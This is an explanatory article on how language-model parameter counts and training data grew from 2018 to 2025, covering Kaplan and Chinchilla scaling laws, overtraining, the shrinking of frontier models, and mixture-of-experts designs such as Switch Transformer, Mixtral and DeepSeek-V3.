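# Parameter counts of language models and the turn to mixture-of-experts designs, 2018–2025

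## How did language models grow from 340 million to 530 billion parameters?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most large ones built since 2018 are neural networks that share one design, the Transformer. The usual measure of their size has been the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. BERT-Large, which Google published in October 2018, had 340 million parameters. In October 2021, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion, roughly 1,560 times as many.

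### What the numbers count

Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in matrices, large grids of numbers arranged in layers, and the text passes through one layer after another. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, give a rule of thumb for the count in a standard model:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The width is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the rule gives 174 billion parameters, compared with the official figure of 175 billion. Because the rule squares the width, a model twice as wide with the same number of layers has four times the parameters.

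Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged 1.4 tokens. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in that study) a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. Google trained BERT differently, hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the text on both sides.

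The measure of success in training is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and it follows from two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, so 4 more. The total is 6 per parameter per token:

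C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out attention, the operations by which tokens draw on one another's content. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts these at usually less than 10% of the total for models of this kind. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need 3,640 days, or nearly ten years, to do this.

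All this applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for each token, and only the parameters in use count towards N in the 6 × N × D rule. Google's Switch Transformer had passed a trillion parameters this way by January 2021, so the table below lists records for dense models only.

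| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | November 2019 (full release) | 1.5 billion | not known (40 GB of text) |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | January 2022 (announced October 2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion |

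The early entries in the last column are rough. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe a million training steps of 128,000 tokens each, or 128 billion in all, but Brown and colleagues later gave a figure of 250 billion for the same model. For GPT-2, ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) repeats OpenAI's figure of 40 GB of internet text. That is probably about 10 billion tokens, judging by the larger version of the dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used, but a model may train on the same text several times.

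The table also makes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 look more abrupt than it was. Brown and colleagues list models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters in between, so GPT-3 was about ten times the size of its largest dense predecessor. More notably, nearly all the extra compute from 2020 on went into larger models, while the number of training tokens, in the last column, barely changed. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens for each parameter, Gopher 1.1 and Megatron-Turing NLG 0.5.

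### Why developers spent their compute on size

Some evidence that larger models perform better came before any formula relating size to performance. Devlin and colleagues trained versions of BERT with between 3 and 24 layers and found that the larger ones did better on every task they tried, including one with only 3,600 labelled examples, where a big model might have been expected to do badly. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 77.9% for the smallest model to 86.6% for the largest. Earlier work on other designs had given mixed results.

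Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as the models and datasets grew. With enough data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the model had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

Under the 6 × N × D rule, a developer with a fixed compute budget can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Ten times the compute therefore called for about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, and a hundred times the compute called for about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

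Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each token, and suggested that model size may matter more than the amount of data. Reaching a given loss took the least compute when they trained a large model and stopped early, at about 10% above the loss it would eventually have reached. Compared with the common practice of training to within about 2% of the final loss, this method used 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

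Brown and colleagues at OpenAI say that, based on the scaling study, they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. One of the smaller GPT-3 models, with 2.7 billion parameters, took about the same compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier relative of BERT with 355 million, because RoBERTa-Large was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. The full GPT-3 was, if anything, smaller than the formula fitted by Kaplan and colleagues recommended. For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives an ideal size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size (how many tokens the model processes between updates).

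GPT-3's larger size improved its performance. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it raised the record from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when the prompt included a few solved examples. Some researchers had argued that further growth would achieve little, because one recent doubling in size had gained only 1.5 points on this test. GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any retraining, and performance with such examples improved faster with size than performance without them. It remained weak on some tests of reading comprehension and of inference between sentences.

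*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) evaluated six DeepMind models on 152 tasks. The models ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and all were trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest, Gopher, beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Scale helped most in reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less in mathematics and logic.

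Even in 2020, there were reasons to be cautious about the 0.73 exponent. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain it, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than anything they had tested. They also noticed that their equations would eventually contradict each other, because their recipe added data so slowly that the predicted loss would fall below what was possible with so little data. They put this point near a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of that estimate. The exponent stood until 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments pointed to a much more even split between parameters and data.

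### Fitting 530 billion parameters onto GPUs

Larger models also had to fit in memory. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) calculate that training takes 20 bytes per parameter: 6 for the parameter itself, which the system stores at two levels of precision, 6 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 8 for the running averages that the training method keeps. A model with 530 billion parameters therefore needs 10.6 terabytes, while each of the graphics processors (GPUs) they used holds 80 gigabytes.

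The engineers divided the work in three ways at once. Tensor parallelism split the matrices inside each layer into 8 slices and gave each slice to a different GPU. These GPUs had to exchange results constantly, so all 8 sat in one server, where the connections were fastest. Pipeline parallelism divided the model's 105 layers into 35 stages of 3 layers, with each stage on its own server. One complete copy of the model therefore took 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs. Data parallelism added more copies, each working on a different part of the training batch, and the copies combined their gradients before every update.

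Each method has a cost. A pipeline stands partly idle while it fills and drains, and the share of ideal speed it reaches is

efficiency = M / (M + P − 1)

where P is the number of stages and M the number of small batches that go through in turn. With 35 stages and 160 small batches this comes to 82%. Adding copies makes things worse, because the engineers cannot enlarge the overall batch without limit before quality suffers, and so each copy gets fewer small batches. Going from 8 copies to 12, Smith and colleagues saw the speed of each GPU fall from 126 to 113 trillion operations a second, out of a theoretical 312. At 12 copies, or 3,360 GPUs, a full batch of nearly 4 million tokens took 44.4 seconds. At that pace 270 billion tokens would take about five weeks.

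Megatron-Turing NLG's loss on held-out text fell from 3.15 after the first billion tokens to 1.85 at the end of training. It improved on GPT-3's benchmark scores, but mostly by small amounts for a model with three times the parameters and 2.7 times the training compute. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 76.6% on LAMBADA against GPT-3's 76.2%, and 80.2% against 78.9% on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a described situation. The big exception was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph of text, where the score rose from 60.5% to 78.2%.

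Gopher, at about half the size, was within about a point on HellaSwag and far ahead on a set of reading questions from English exams (71.6% against 47.9%), though DeepMind had used a different prompt format there. Smaller models trained specifically for a task still did much better, scoring 93.9% on HellaSwag, for instance. These results fit the scaling law, which predicts that tripling the parameters cuts loss by only about 8%, but they show how much larger a model now had to be to gain a few more points.

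### How steady was the growth?

A list of record holders leaves out the rest of the field. Working with the research group Epoch, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) examined 238 notable machine learning systems from the 1950s to 2022, including 71 language models, in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. A system qualified as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, recognised historical importance, a benchmark record or an important practical use. Among the 109 systems from before 2018, model size grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, doubling roughly every three years. Among the 129 systems from 2018 on, it grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or about eightfold, doubling every four months.

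The second rate is not very reliable. Its trend line accounts for only 31% of the variation in (logarithmic) size (R² = 0.31), compared with 62% for the earlier period. Villalobos and colleagues thought that two separate groups might describe the data better. The 102 systems below 20 billion parameters grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, though this fit is also loose (R² = 0.25). The 27 systems above 70 billion showed no trend (R² = 0.00).

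On this reading, much of the eightfold annual growth comes from a group of very large models that appeared with GPT-3 in 2020 and then stayed about the same size. However, the sample has only 27 systems, and the uncertainty range for their growth runs from a 60% annual decline to an annual increase of almost 60%. Villalobos and colleagues also warn that sorting so few systems by both date and size risks finding patterns in noise.

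Few models fell between the two groups, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers called this scarcity the parameter gap. They simulated smooth growth with random scatter and put the chance of so wide a gap at around 1 in 100,000, but at 1 in 50 for language models alone, where the gap mainly lies. The dataset also left out some models in this range. It excluded a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic that did not meet the criteria, and a 62-billion version of Google's PaLM, because it took only the largest model from each paper.

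Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations, one of which is an engineering threshold. Engineers can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters within a single server of 8 or 16 GPUs. They have to split a larger model across servers, as Microsoft and Nvidia did, and rewrite much of their code. Once a team has done that work, it has little reason to stop at 30 billion. The threshold exists, but the practitioners Villalobos and colleagues consulted did not name it as a major factor in their decisions.

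The other explanation is competition. GPT-3 was ten times larger than earlier language models, so anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text had to build at a similar scale, but everyone else could stay small. The models fit this explanation fairly well, since most of those above the gap set records in English or Chinese text generation, while many below it served other languages or tried out new methods. Yet the word-representation system Word2vec had also been a tenfold jump in size, and no gap followed. Villalobos and colleagues considered competition the better supported of the two explanations but were not confident that it accounted for the whole gap. By 2022 the gap had narrowed from a full order of magnitude to about half of one, and they expected it to disappear within a couple of years.

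## Why did developers start training smaller models on more data?

In March 2022, three months after presenting Gopher, DeepMind reported that Gopher and its rivals were too large for the amount of compute used to train them. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the compute-optimal split between model size and training data, which is the split that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

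DeepMind's 2022 paper "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, whereas OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. This came to about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for GPT-3 and the larger dense models that followed it. By the new estimates, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what OpenAI had used, and a trillion-parameter model would be compute-optimal only with more than 200 times the compute used to train DeepMind's Gopher.

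### How DeepMind estimated the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. In the first, they trained models of many sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, spent each on models of different sizes and plotted the final loss against size. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too few tokens. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50 by the first method and 0.49 by the second.

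The remaining method was to fit a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. Combined with the 6 × N × D rule, the formula implies that the best model size is proportional to compute raised to the power β / (α + β). If α and β are equal, that power is one half, and parameters and tokens grow at the same rate. DeepMind's constants gave a power of 0.46.

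The gap between 0.46 and 0.50 looks small, but it adds up over many orders of magnitude. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had followed its study with a model trained on 20. They recovered the results of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

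L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

This version gives a power of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the original authors confirmed. The same fault made the uncertainty range implausibly narrow. A range that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

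The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rough figure. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with anything from 4 to 40. But the ratio holds up well against errors in the recorded parameter counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the counts DeepMind listed for its models differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same designs. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time.

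### Chinchilla against the larger models

To test the prediction, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as it had for Gopher. The last two columns of the table show what the refitted formula gives for four models, as if all of them had been trained on DeepMind's data.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6 × N × D) | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited training |
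|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 |

By 2021 developers were spending heavily to reduce the loss due to limited model size, which was smaller than the loss due to limited training data. Megatron-Turing NLG has nearly twice Gopher's parameters, but this lowers the loss by only 0.01. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.03 compared with Gopher, but its additional training data lowers it by almost 0.06.

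Chinchilla also outperformed larger models on most benchmark tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and was ahead in 51 subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62. Chinchilla had less than a seventh as many parameters as Megatron-Turing NLG and used about two-thirds as much training compute, but it scored higher on four of the five tests that allow a direct comparison. Its lead on those four ranged from 0.6 points (HellaSwag) to 5.5 points (BoolQ), and it trailed by 0.2 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

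Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than the amount of training data. DeepMind had also switched to a better training algorithm, and Chinchilla's training text, four times as large, was more likely to include test material. In a smaller experiment that allows a cleaner comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues used 10²¹ FLOP to train each of two models, one with 4.7 billion parameters, the best size under the 2020 law, and one with 2.8 billion, the best size by their own estimate. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

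A larger model trained on less data could still outperform a smaller one if a company spent enough on compute. Google's PaLM, released shortly after Chinchilla, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks, but training it took about five times the compute. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), a summary on DeepMind's website, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that PaLM's compute would have been better spent training a model with 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens.

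### Why the 2020 scaling law recommended larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a model they judged partway through had not yet benefited from the lower rate. Their guess was reasonable, but later experiments showed that the schedule played only a small role.

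Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a tiny share of the parameters in a model as large as GPT-3, but about half of them in a model with 20 million. As a small model grows, its non-embedding parameter count therefore increases by a much larger factor than its total. By Pearce and Song's formula, a hundredfold increase in non-embedding parameters, from 100,000 to 10 million, is only a ninefold increase in the total.

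Pearce and Song then assumed that the Chinchilla formula was right and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found with their small models and method of counting parameters. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team published. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

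In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old result and then removed its causes one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the power was initially 0.84, near the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which turns its output into token probabilities, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, and scaling it to model size lowered the power to 0.60. Kaplan and colleagues had used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so the smallest ones needed extra data just to get through it. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, DeepMind's proposed remedy, lowered the power only to 0.57. Tuning the batch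 size and other settings for each model size gave 0.50, even with a constant learning rate.

The two studies weigh the causes of the discrepancy differently, but both attribute it to details that distort results for small models and have less effect on large ones. OpenAI had extrapolated from small models when it planned GPT-3.

### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of using it. Each token a model reads or writes after training takes about 2 operations per parameter, so over its lifetime

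total compute ≈ 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that minimises the total computation for training and use at a given quality. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. A model with 7 billion parameters can match that quality if it is trained on more tokens. Running the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² operations and the extra training takes about 0.7 × 10²², so the total falls by 17%. Training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal is called overtraining.

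The case for training a smaller model on more data is stronger when measured in money than in operations. Operations cost more when a model is in use, because it generates output one token at a time, which can leave a GPU working at around 1% of its theoretical speed, compared with about 50% in training. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter model built to the Chinchilla rule needs only 1.3% more operations than the most efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants, so both percentages are approximate.

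Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to find out whether small models keep improving when trained on much more data. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for a model with 150 million parameters, and at up to 1,000 for larger models. However, it fell more slowly in the longer runs than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter.

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. In its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3*, Meta acknowledged that a larger model could match it with less training compute, but said that smaller models were generally preferable because they are much cheaper to run.

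As a rough estimate from the refitted Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss as Llama 3 8B would have about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. Llama 3 8B took over five times as much compute to train, but it needs less than a quarter as much for each token in use, so its total compute is lower after about 11 trillion tokens of use. The formula overstates the benefit of very long training, so the true break-even point in compute is probably higher. The break-even point in money could be much lower because GPUs generate text inefficiently.

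Meta aimed for the compute-optimal size with Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company's scaling experiments put the optimum for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla ratio, so the best ratio evidently varies with the data and the scale. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. An exact match mattered little because performance near the optimum becomes less sensitive to model size as budgets grow.

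Developers have since taken overtraining much further. Alibaba trained all its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 tokens per parameter for the model with 0.6 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 had 22 training tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives 20 tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio, and notes that developers often go far beyond it for models that will serve many requests.

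### Why the leading models shrank

By late 2024, even the best models seemed to be getting smaller. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close to a tenth the size of GPT-4, and attributed this to five developments.

The Chinchilla result was one reason, though Erdil called it a one-time effect. Going from about 1 training token per parameter to 20 makes the best model for a given compute budget roughly four times smaller. After that, the best size goes back to growing with the square root of compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about 65 times Chinchilla's training compute and is nearly six times as large.

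Growing demand was another reason. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, companies had far more users to serve than they had probably planned for, which made overtraining worthwhile. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta kept its 70-billion-parameter model the same size but raised the training data from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. Erdil doubted that spending on inference (running trained models) would grow as fast again. If he was right, this was also largely a one-time effect. Heavy use is still a reason to keep models small, but companies would have reason to make them even smaller only if use rose further relative to training.

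Erdil did not describe distillation, longer reasoning or synthetic data as one-time effects. Distillation means training a small model to match a larger one, for example on text the larger one generated. Erdil suspected that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both distilled. Alibaba used distillation openly. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes a small Qwen3 model that, after its initial training, was distilled from a larger one in the same family. Someone still has to train the large model first, so distillation reduces the size of the models companies serve more than the size of the largest ones they build.

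Longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, as in Erdil's example, speed and low cost matter much more. Longer reasoning favours small models only up to a point, however. *Inference Scaling Laws*, a 2024 study of mathematics problems, found that with little compute per question it was best to sample many answers from a small model. With more compute, a larger model did better because the small one had stopped improving. In the study's fitted equation, the best model size grows about sevenfold when compute per question grows tenfold. Erdil likewise expected the best size to rise again as hardware became cheaper.

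Synthetic data, which developers generate with other models, lets them put more compute into each training token without enlarging the model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on such text, with 264 tokens per parameter. That is 13 times the Chinchilla ratio, but a tiny fraction of the ratio Alibaba used for a model of the same size. When Erdil wrote, some companies had not fully adopted synthetic data or longer reasoning, so models could still shrink further. However, Erdil thought very small models probably had limits, even with excellent data.

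## How do mixture-of-experts models work, and why did they spread?

Overtraining and distillation reduce the computation needed to run a model by making it smaller, whereas a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model stays large but uses only some of its parameters for each token. By 2026, MoE had become the usual design for the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token.

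### One token's path through a layer

In each layer of a Transformer, a feed-forward block follows the attention step and processes each token on its own. These blocks hold most of the parameters. To build an MoE model, engineers replace each feed-forward block, or every second one, with several parallel blocks called experts. A router, usually a single small matrix, chooses the experts for each token.

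Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2 per token. A token reaches the layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, x. The router multiplies x by its matrix and gets one score for each expert. Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 for expert 3 and 1.0 for expert 6. The router converts them into weights that add up to 1, here 0.73 and 0.27. Both experts process x, and the layer's output is

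y = 0.73 × E₃(x) + 0.27 × E₆(x)

The model does not run the other six experts for this token. The next layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to different experts in both layers.

Training improves the router's choices by adjusting the weights on the selected experts' outputs. It cannot adjust the choices directly, because an expert is either selected or not. If giving more weight to expert 3's output would have improved the prediction, training raises that expert's score, and the router becomes more likely to pick it for similar tokens.

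Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, found little sign that Mixtral's experts specialize by subject, despite the name. The model's routers spread biology abstracts and philosophy papers over the experts in nearly the same way. The patterns that did appear had more to do with syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation.

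### Why routers need balancing

An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, which makes the router favour it even more. If nothing corrects this, a few experts can end up handling nearly all the tokens. The other experts' parameters are then wasted, and because experts are usually on different processors, much of the hardware sits idle while the busiest processors finish.

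The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, as Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer did in *Switch Transformers* (2021):

balancing loss = α × n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert. With perfectly even routing, the penalty equals α, which was 0.01. If the router sent every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty would be n times as large, or 1.28 with 128 experts. That is about equal to the entire prediction loss of the paper's 128-expert model (1.31), so training strongly discourages such routing.

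Each expert could also process only a fixed number of tokens per batch, usually a little more than an equal share. If a token's expert was full, the token skipped it and went on to the next layer unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

### A trillion parameters in 2021

Earlier MoE models sent each token to at least two experts, because researchers thought a router could learn only by comparing experts. Google's Switch Transformer sent each token to just one, which reduced computation and communication between processors without lowering quality.

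Fedus and colleagues compared their models with T5, Google's family of dense models. Switch-Base, which had 64 experts and used as many operations per token as T5-Base, reached the same quality in one-seventh of the time on the same hardware. It was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times as many operations per token. The largest version, Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer. It reached a given loss four times as fast as T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters.

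Yet most developers kept building dense models for several years, because these were simpler and still improving with size. Switch-C has about 140 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, and its parameters take up 3.1 terabytes at two bytes each. No single processor can hold all the experts, so every MoE layer has to send tokens to the processors that hold their assigned experts and then back.

Training was also less stable. One model's loss diverged when the model ran entirely in a 16-bit number format, and the researchers fixed this by switching only the router to 32 bits. Switch-XXL was still sometimes unstable with this change, and the team stopped its training early. It had 395 billion parameters but used several times as many operations per token as Switch-C.

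Results after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) were also uneven. Switch-C and Switch-XXL predicted text about equally well, but on SQuAD, a reading test, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Switch-XXL scored 87.5, below T5's 89.3, though it had been trained on only about half as much text. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, Switch-XXL scored 47.5, above T5-XXL's 42.9. Extra parameters seemed to help more with recalling facts than with reasoning.

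### Does the advantage fade as models grow?

At DeepMind, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, looked for a general rule. They trained 168 models, with three kinds of router and up to 512 experts, and fitted a formula that in simplified form reads

log L = a log N + b log n + c (log N × log n) + d

where N is the number of parameters used per token and n the number of experts. Adding experts helped at every size they tried. But the fitted c was positive, which means that the gain shrinks as N grows and disappears when log N = −b/c. For the best router this point lay at 937 billion parameters per token, and for the other two at 83 and 85 billion.

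Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, and warned that the cutoff would probably rise with more data. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the amount of data vary. They also varied the size of the experts, dividing each one into G smaller ones and sending each token to G times as many. This leaves the total and active parameters unchanged but gives the router more combinations to choose from. Their formula adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

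L = c + (g / G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

N is now the total number of parameters, and a, b, c, g and the exponents are fitted constants. The loss falls as G rises, although in practice the router needs a lot of compute when the experts are very small.

MoE models need longer training than dense ones to be competitive. If models grow while the amount of data stays fixed, they all end up undertrained and dense models eventually do better, which explains the 2022 cutoff. When Krajewski and colleagues gave each model the best amount of data for its compute, MoE's advantage grew with scale. To match an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, a dense model needed 20 times the compute, and above 10²⁵ FLOP it needed more than 40 times.

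The explanation is persuasive, but the figure of 40 is much less certain because it is extrapolated from small models. The largest model in the study had 3.7 billion total parameters, and 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly 100,000 times the compute of its largest run. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law had already shown that results from small models can be misleading.

### Mixtral 8x7B

Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than the 56 billion parameters its name suggests, because only the feed-forward blocks exist in eight versions, called experts. Each of the model's 32 layers has its own eight experts, and each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, or 176 million parameters in total.

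| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (8 per layer, 2 active) | 45.10 billion | 11.27 billion |
| Attention | 1.34 billion | 1.34 billion |
| Token tables at input and output | 0.26 billion | 0.26 billion |
| Routers and other small parts | 0.001 billion | 0.001 billion |
| Whole model | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

Mixtral therefore needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model but only about as much computation per token as a 13-billion one.

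Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with Llama 2 70B, a dense Meta model with more than five times as many active parameters. Mixtral scored higher on 9 of 12 benchmarks. The two were almost level on MMLU (70.6% against 69.9%), but Mixtral was far ahead on the MATH problems (28.4% against 13.8%) and on HumanEval, a programming test (40.2% against 29.3%). It scored 3.2 points lower on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and did worse on reading comprehension.

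Some of this lead probably came from Mistral's data and training methods. The company's dense model, Mistral 7B, had already beaten Llama 2 13B on MMLU, by 62.5% to 55.6%. Mixtral scored 8 points higher than Mistral 7B, with 1.8 times as many active parameters.

### DeepSeek-V3

A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek used many more experts and made each one much smaller. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. All but 3 of its 61 layers contain 256 experts, and the router picks 8 of them. Each expert has 44 million parameters, a quarter as many as a Mixtral expert. The router can choose among about 410 trillion groups of eight experts, compared with 28 pairs in Mixtral.

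Every token also passes through one shared expert, regardless of which experts the router selects. The shared expert can learn what is useful for processing nearly all tokens, so the other experts do not each have to learn it.

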